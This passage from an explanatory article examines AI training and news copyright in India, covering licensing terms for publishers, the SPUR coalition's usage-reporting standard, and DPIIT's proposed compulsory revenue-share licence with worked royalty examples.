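A paywalled archive is also valuable, particularly if it is in an Indian language. The open web contains far less Tamil or Gujarati than English, so a developer that wants its model to write well in those languages has fewer substitutes for a newspaper archive.

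Video may be ANI's best asset. The public versions on YouTube are edited and compressed. A company training a video generator would probably prefer the original footage, with dates, places and descriptions attached, and only ANI can provide that.

A publisher that blocks OpenAI's own crawler may still find its reports in an AI company's answers, because the company can get them through an intermediary. Alex Springer, the technical lead of the publishers' coalition SPUR, told Digiday (*SPUR publishes AI content tracking standard*) that AI companies can easily get free credits from scraping services such as Exa and Parallel and reach publishers' content at once, whereas a proper licence takes much longer.

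Publishers also worry about disappearing from search results. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0, a technical standard released in December 2025, lets a website state in machine-readable form that search engines may list its pages but not use them in AI answers. The website can also state a price. More than 1,500 organisations had endorsed the standard at release, according to the RSL Technical Steering Committee's *RSL AI Licensing 1.0 Now an Official Industry Standard with New Capabilities* (2025). RSL can express a publisher's terms more precisely than robots.txt, but it is no more binding in India.

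Visits from Google's ordinary search results to more than 2,500 websites fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use*. A publisher that gets fewer readers from Google has less to lose by refusing its AI products, but it also has less money, which may push it to accept a poor offer.

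Gopa Menon, co-founder of the firm theblurr, told exchange4media after the ruling that "leverage now comes from differentiation, not just ownership". This is true of the current market, and it leaves many small outlets in a weak bargaining position. A site that mostly rewrites agency reports owns the copyright in its wording but offers developers little they cannot find elsewhere.

### The terms of a licence

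Legal 500 advises publishers to cover training, retrieval for live answers, and the display of extracts separately in their contracts, because these uses differ in value and legal risk. If a publisher sells "use of its content in AI products" for a single fee, the developer may later say that the fee covered training, even if the publisher had set the price only for links.

Developers can pay publishers a lump sum, pay them per use, or combine fixed and variable payments. Sen says most serious deals combine a guaranteed minimum with a payment based on use or revenue, and expects the same in India. Neil Vogel, the chief executive of the American publisher People Inc., calls Microsoft's pay-per-use marketplace "a la carte" and OpenAI's lump sum "all you can eat", according to Digiday. A lump sum suits training, because the developer may copy an article only once. Payment per use suits live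 answers better, though a small publisher would still want a guaranteed minimum in case the chatbot's users lose interest in its subjects.

The contract has to state how long it lasts and where it applies. Under Sections 19 and 30A of the Copyright Act, a licence lasts five years if it states no duration, and is presumed to cover only India if it states no territory. A licence limited to India would be useless to a developer that trains its models in Texas, and a publisher can charge for extending the territory.

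The terms for ending a licence need particular care because a developer that stops fetching new articles and deletes its stored copies still has the models it trained on them. The contract should therefore settle whether the developer may keep selling those models, whether it may use them to build new ones, and whether it owes a further fee for doing either.

Legal 500 also recommends rights to reports and audits, and suggests that developers insist on warranties that the publisher owns the material it licenses, since photographs, interviews and syndicated articles often belong to someone else. Older contracts with freelancers may also cause problems. Since 2012 the Copyright Act has limited an assignment of copyright to the media and modes of exploitation in commercial use when the assignment was made, unless the contract specifically mentions others. A photographer who assigned his rights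 in 2014 could argue that the assignment did not cover AI training.

While the appeal is pending, both sides also have reason to ask for terms about the litigation. A publisher could ask for a training fee that rises if the courts eventually hold that training needs permission, and a developer could ask for one that falls if they hold that it doesn't. The developer will probably want a release from claims over past copying. The publisher has reason to price that separately, since in the example above it was worth at least 1 crore even after the order. A developer will also want the contract to say that taking a licence is not an admission that it needed one, because ANI is using OpenAI's other deals as evidence of such an admission.

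### How publishers have responded

Indian publishers were asking to be paid before the ruling. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, speakers from The Hindu, The Times of India, Amar Ujala and Dainik Bhaskar called for talks with technology companies on terms that reflect the value of verified reporting, according to JournalismPakistan's *Indian news leaders push tech firms to fairly value journalism*. Since July, neither the DNPA nor Digipub, an association of digital news outlets, appears to have issued a public statement on the order.

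Digipub has instead joined the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR). The Guardian, the Financial Times, The Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched SPUR in February 2026 to agree common standards for how AI companies use and pay for journalism. By October its members were 80 publishers and associations from more than 20 countries. Digipub is the only Indian organisation among the members Press Gazette lists, and it joined in the same month as The New York Times, The Economist and Agence France-Presse. ANI's foreign counterparts, including the Associated Press and The Canadian Press, are also members.

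SPUR does not negotiate for its members. Several founders, including The Guardian, have signed their own AI deals, and a Guardian executive quoted in *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion* (Tobitt, 2026) said the coalition is not arguing for collective licensing. SPUR therefore gives a small Indian outlet no direct bargaining power, though it may provide better information.

In early October SPUR released a standard for AI companies to report how they use news. Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* sets out the five events it covers. Suppose a user asks a chatbot why onion prices have risen in Nashik:

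- The system fetches a newspaper's report on the onion market, which the standard calls retrieval.
- It gives the text to the model as a basis for the answer, which is grounding.
- The answer names the newspaper or links to it, which is citation.
- The user sees part of the report in the answer, which is display.
- The user clicks the link or shares the answer, which is engagement.

A publisher can already see the first event in its own server records, but only the AI company knows about the grounding and what the user then saw. Under the draft terms described in *SPUR publishes 'common language' for tracking AI use of publisher content* (Tobitt, 2026), a company that follows the standard would report each event, as it happens, to a destination the publisher chooses. If the newspaper learned that the chatbot had used its onion report in 40,000 answers and sent it 300 readers, it would know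 roughly what to charge and have some of the evidence of lost readers that ANI lacked. The released version covers other media as well as text, which would suit an agency that sells video.

No AI company has to use the standard. SPUR invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join an advisory board on implementing it. Google told Digiday only that it often talks to SPUR and similar groups, and the others did not reply before publication. Trials with AI companies were still to come in October, though Springer said that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had begun to release their own usage reports. An Indian publisher that wants the standard's reports will have to require them in its licence. If it also sells training rights, it will need a separate clause for them, because none of the five events shows that a developer has trained a model on its articles.

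## Would the government's proposed compulsory licence settle the matter?

Parliament could replace much of this bargaining with a fixed royalty. In December 2025 a committee set up by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees India's Copyright Office, proposed a compulsory blanket licence for AI training. Under the plan in DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed if they paid a share of their revenue, and owners could not refuse. The law would largely settle whether developers may train on news in future, at least for companies that Indian copyright law covers, but it would settle much less about chatbots' answers.

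### How the licence would work

The committee included civil servants, intellectual-property lawyers, an academic and two representatives of Nasscom, the software industry's association. One of the lawyers was Ramanujan, who also advised Justice Bansal. Most of the technology companies the committee consulted wanted an exception that would let them train for free, and the content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licences, but the committee proposed neither.

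The government's proposal would create a single non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), which rights holders would form and the government would designate. Its members would be copyright societies and similar organisations, one for each class of work. A government-appointed committee would set the royalty as a percentage of the revenue from AI systems trained on copyrighted works, and the courts could review the rate. CRCAT would collect the royalties and divide them among its members, which would pay the individual rights holders.

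Owners would not have to join a society, but they would have to register their works in a central database. According to Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India*, a Welfare Fund would hold royalties for creators who have no organisation to collect for them. If those creators did not form an organisation within three years, the money would go to community projects.

Singh (2026) explains in *India's First GenAI Litigation And The Case For A Statutory Licensing Model* that developers would owe nothing until they commercialised a model. They would also have to disclose the broad categories and general sources of their training data, but no confidential details, according to LawChakra's *AI Training on Copyrighted Content Must Be Paid For*. This disclosure might not show whether a developer had copied a particular newspaper. But because the royalties would go to owners who had registered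 their works, a publisher would apparently not need to prove copying. ANI has yet to identify one of its articles in OpenAI's training data, so it would find claiming royalties much easier than a trial.

### Why owners could not opt out

The committee considered letting owners opt out, as the European Union does, but decided this would mainly help large companies. Small creators may not know they can opt out, and they cannot check whether a developer has complied. Other people may already have copied the work and removed the information that identified its owner. The committee also thought an opt-out achieves little unless developers disclose exactly what they trained on, and it considered such disclosure too burdensome for them. It also worried that if many owners opted out, models would be less accurate and more biased.

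The point about small creators is convincing, since a regional poet is unlikely to edit a robots.txt file. But the committee also complained that an opt-out shifts the burden from the user of a work to its creator, and its own plan would partly do the same, because the poet would have to register each work to receive any money.

Nasscom dissented in August 2025 and recommended an exception for text and data mining, including commercial mining, where the developer has lawful access to the work. Owners could reserve works on the open web with a machine-readable opt-out and protect the rest by contract. The Takshashila Institution's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026) similarly favours an opt-out for public material and commercial licences for private datasets. Under both plans, a publisher that took no action would receive no payment.

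In *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, researchers at Jindal Global Law School suggest a compromise that would let copyright owners opt out of the paid licence. They expect fewer owners to opt out than under an unpaid exception, because those who did would give up their royalties. This would suit a publisher with a valuable archive, which could opt out and negotiate, while a small weekly could stay and collect royalties. Developers would have to negotiate again, but probably with far fewer owners.

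### One licence or many?

In the July order, Justice Bansal wrote that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if training required "licenses from multiple sources". Bar and Bench reported in its headline that the court differed with the DPIIT paper. Thyagarajan points out in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the committee wanted developers to pay statutory royalties, whereas the judge provisionally found that OpenAI's training did not infringe copyright.

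The remark does not conflict with a single statutory licence, at least if the judge was thinking of the difficulty of negotiating. A developer would deal with one body on fixed terms, and nobody could hold out for a higher price. The committee had made much the same objection to voluntary licensing. It thought the internet might contain works by a billion owners and that a developer could not realistically negotiate with them all.

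The judge may instead have meant the total price. One licence can cost as much as a thousand separate ones, so the proposed licence would conflict with his remark if the government's committee set the rate too high. A royalty of 1% of revenue is unlikely to make a model unviable, but one of 30% might. Justice Bansal was also deciding whether to grant an injunction, not what Parliament should enact, so his remark is a weak argument against the licence.

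His finding on fair dealing is a more serious obstacle. Kaushik argues that the order has materially altered the premise of the working paper, which he reads as assuming that training infringes copyright. Although the committee expressly declined to decide that question, its plan is easier to justify if developers would otherwise be liable, because they would then get legal protection in return for the royalty. Agrawal (2026), in *A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI*, objected in January that the committee designed a remedy without first showing that anyone had done wrong, and the July order strengthens that objection.

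Justice Bansal's interim ruling does not rule out the proposed licence, because a legislature can require payment for a use it allows. Germany, for example, has long let people make private copies of music and films while charging the makers of copying equipment a levy that goes to rights holders. The committee also anticipated such a ruling, and noted that interim judgments set no precedent and that appeals could take years.

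But if Parliament added the licence and left Section 52 unchanged, a developer could cite the July order, say that it needed no licence and refuse to pay. The Cyril Shroff Centre thinks Parliament must either limit the licence to copying that is not fair dealing or require payment even for fair dealing. If the courts uphold Justice Bansal's reading, the first option would bring publishers very little money.

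### Would developers pay for something they may already do?

Most AI developers would probably not take a licence voluntarily. In July 2025 the Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told the Indian government that relying solely on direct or statutory licensing might be impractical, and asked for an explicit copyright exception instead. The July interim order has since given developers a provisional version of that exception, free of charge.

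Unlike the order, however, the licence would cover books, songs and photographs as well as articles, and would not require a developer to show that its copying was fair. It would also remain in force if an appeal court rejected Justice Bansal's reading of "private".

A small developer might find that worth buying. The Bengaluru start-up that copied 150 newspapers' articles in January 2027 would owe 9 crore rupees if it lost in late 2030. If it earns 50 crore a year and the royalty is 1%, it would pay 50 lakh (5 million) a year, or about 2 crore over the four years. Leaving aside legal costs, the royalty would be cheaper if the start-up put its chance of losing above about 22% (2 ÷ 9). The royalty would also protect the company from a court loss, the one result that could close it.

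OpenAI has less to gain from the licence. A percentage of its revenue would be a much larger sum, it can afford to lose a lawsuit, and it has a second defence because it trains its models abroad. It would probably pay only if the law clearly required it to.

### From a developer's revenue to one newspaper's share

The proposal leaves the royalty percentage to the rate committee, so the numbers in this example are invented. An Indian developer earns 1,000 crore rupees (10 billion) a year from its AI models and pays a 1% royalty. CRCAT and its members spend a tenth of the royalty on administration. Half of the rest goes to text, and the organisation responsible for text pays owners by the word.

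A Hindi newspaper has registered ten years of its articles. At 200 articles a day and 400 words each, that is about 300 million words. All the owners together have registered 150 billion, so the newspaper has 0.2% of the total.

| Step | Calculation | Rupees |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty the developer pays | 1% of 1,000 crore | 10 crore |
| Left after administration | 90% of 10 crore | 9 crore |
| Share for text | 50% of 9 crore | 4.5 crore |
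| The newspaper's share | 0.2% of 4.5 crore | 90,000 |

The newspaper would get 90,000 rupees a year, less than one reporter's salary. If twenty such developers paid, it would get 18 lakh rupees a year. The Cyril Shroff Centre likewise predicts that each owner's share would be too small to encourage anyone to create more. But a newspaper that no AI company would ever approach may otherwise get nothing, and it would receive the royalty every year without having to sue.

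The result depends heavily on which revenue counts. According to the Cyril Shroff Centre, the committee would charge the percentage on a developer's global revenue. Suppose a foreign company earns 50,000 crore worldwide, including 2,000 crore from India. On the same assumptions, the newspaper would receive 45 lakh a year if the percentage applied to global revenue, but only 1.8 lakh if it applied to Indian revenue.

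The method of dividing the money also matters, because payment by the word would reward bulk. A website could fill the database with machine-written articles unless the law excluded them, and the committee left the copyright status of AI-generated works to a second paper. ANI would have a particular difficulty because its subscribers publish its reports, and the database would have to credit each report once, to the right owner. The Cyril Shroff Centre doubts that the member organisations could check authorship and remove duplicates among so many works. Paying by quality would avoid rewarding bulk, but somebody would have to compare the value of different kinds of work, such as an investigation and a poem.

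### What publishers would lose

ANI told the committee that AI developers already buy licences from foreign news organisations, and that Indian creators must not miss out. It wanted the right to make such deals, but the compulsory licence would remove that right for training. A newspaper could no longer sell one developer exclusive training rights, because every other developer would be entitled to train on the same text. It also could not refuse a company whose product it considered harmful to journalism.

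The licence's effect on publishers depends on what the law allows now. If ANI is correct that training already needs permission, the licence would take a valuable right from publishers in return for a fixed price. If Justice Bansal is correct that publishers have no such right over free articles, the licence would give them money they cannot currently demand. Publishers that oppose the plan are therefore relying partly on ANI winning its appeal.

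Copyright owners would have little say over the price. The Cyril Shroff Centre says the proposed rate committee has too few representatives of owners or developers, and doubts that a review every three years is frequent enough for AI. In its *Comments on the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, CUTS raises concerns about competition and prefers rules that allow consensual arrangements. The DPIIT committee answers that courts could review the rate. That would protect owners against an unlawful or irrational rate, but a court might well accept one that was merely low.

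Creative-industry groups have made similar complaints in Australia, where the government is considering statutory licensing among other options. In a letter to the prime minister on 2 November, an alliance of these groups, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), warned that creators would receive a tiny fraction of their works' value and that the market for voluntary licences would end.

The second warning seems too strong for news, because publishers could still sell fast feeds, unpublished archives and the right to display their reports in answers. But they would find it hard to charge extra for training alone once every developer had a statutory right to train on their work.

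The lack of an opt-out may also conflict with India's treaty obligations, which is why the Takshashila Institution's *DPIIT's attempt at bridging AI training and copyright* (2025) identifies it as a key question for the consultation. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, lets countries permit copying in "certain special cases" that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm the author's interests. Paying owners helps India meet the last condition, but a licence covering every work and every commercial developer is harder to call a special case. The convention also says that authors' rights may not depend on formalities, so foreign authors might object to registering before they could be paid.

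### What AI firms object to

Because the royalty would be a share of revenue, even a company that loses money would owe it. The Cyril Shroff Centre notes that the plan has no exemption for developers with low revenue, and thinks this could burden India's young AI industry. The committee's defenders can reply that developers would pay nothing before their first sale and that a small company would owe only a small amount. At 1%, a start-up with revenue of 20 crore and costs of 60 crore would owe 20 lakh, which would hardly affect its survival. At 10% it would owe 2 crore, and the objection would be much stronger. Exempting the smallest companies would cost copyright owners little.

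Charging royalties on global revenue is harder to defend. The committee justified revenue sharing partly because India is a large market for AI companies, but that is a reason to share what they earn in India. If 30 countries each charged 1% of worldwide revenue, a developer would owe 30% of it. Charging royalties only on Indian revenue would avoid this, but in the example above it would cut the newspaper's royalty from the foreign company by 96%.

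Some economists object to any payment for training. The committee quotes a working paper from Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, which says such payments would be a windfall for copyright owners because nobody wrote the works to sell them to AI developers. A study commissioned by the record industry argues instead that generated music competes with the songs a model has learned from, and that models keep needing new material. The need for new material is real for news, but a chatbot gets this morning's events mainly by retrieval, which a training royalty would not cover.

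Developers may also argue about what counts as AI revenue. A company that charges for a chatbot can report its subscription revenue, but one that puts AI answers in an ad-funded search engine would have to decide how much of its advertising revenue came from the model. A developer that gives its model away might earn nothing, while another company builds a profitable service on it. The IT ministry supported the plan in December 2025 but warned that ambiguity in calculating or distributing royalties could lead to disputes, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY backs DPIIT’s hybrid framework on use of copyrighted content* (2025).

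### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

The plan has stalled. DPIIT invited comments for 30 days and then extended the deadline to 6 February 2026. It has released no revised or final version since, according to Hindustan Times' *Government panel to study AI-copyright hasn’t met since June* (2026). The second paper, on AI-generated works, was due in February but still unfinished in October. Three committee members told the newspaper that the panel had not met since June and that the government's interest had faded. One of them said the public had not pushed back much. No draft bill has followed, and no minister appears to have said publicly since July whether the government still wants the licence.

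The committee had stopped meeting before Justice Bansal ruled in July, so his order did not cause the delay, but it may prolong it. Developers can now train on free articles with some legal support, so they have little reason to press for a law that would make them pay. If the Division Bench rejects Justice Bansal's reading of Section 52, developers might ask Parliament for legislation themselves.

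The government has also changed its position before. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the working paper, notes that in February 2024 the commerce ministry considered the existing law adequate and said that developers needed permission for commercial uses beyond the fair-dealing exceptions. Publishers and developers would therefore be unwise to assume that Parliament will enact the licence in its present form, or at all.

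### What the licence would leave open

If OpenAI wins the argument in its November filing, it would owe no royalty for training on American servers. The Cyril Shroff Centre expects other developers to keep or move their training outside India for the same reason. Parliament could prevent this by charging companies for selling AI services in India, wherever they trained their models. But a charge on sales would look more like a tax than a copyright licence, a comparison Scaria (2026) raises in the title *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?*

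The licence would cover only works that a developer had accessed lawfully, so the protection a paywall gives would depend on how "lawful access" is defined. A developer might buy one ordinary newspaper subscription, download the whole archive and claim a right to train on it. The newspaper could forbid this in its terms, but if such terms overrode the licence, any owner could opt out by contract. Parliament would also have to say whether a crawler that ignores robots.txt has lawful access. The Cyril Shroff Centre fears that publishers would respond by putting more work behind paywalls, leaving readers with less free news.

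The committee proposes applying the licence retroactively, so developers would owe royalties on successful models they had already trained. Parliament would have to decide whether royalties were due from a model's launch or only from the date the law took effect. India's constitution forbids retrospective criminal punishment but not retrospective civil laws, although both sides could challenge the change as unfair. Unless Parliament exempted pending suits, ANI's claim for damages over training might become a claim to a share of the royalties.

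As the Cyril Shroff Centre describes the plan, lawful access would be required only for future training, so a company that had trained on pirated books could pay the royalty and receive a licence for them. The committee would leave past unlawful access to the courts, but the centre thinks judges would have to treat the copying as licensed. A clause preserving owners' claims over pirated copies would solve this.

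The licence would cover training, not retrieval. The News Broadcasters & Digital Association told the committee that AI systems' real-time summaries compete directly with its members for revenue. A training royalty would not stop those summaries or set a price for them, and a developer that paid it could still be liable for an answer that reproduced a substantial part of an article. The committee planned to cover liability for infringing answers in its second paper, but its list of topics for that paper does not mention retrieval.
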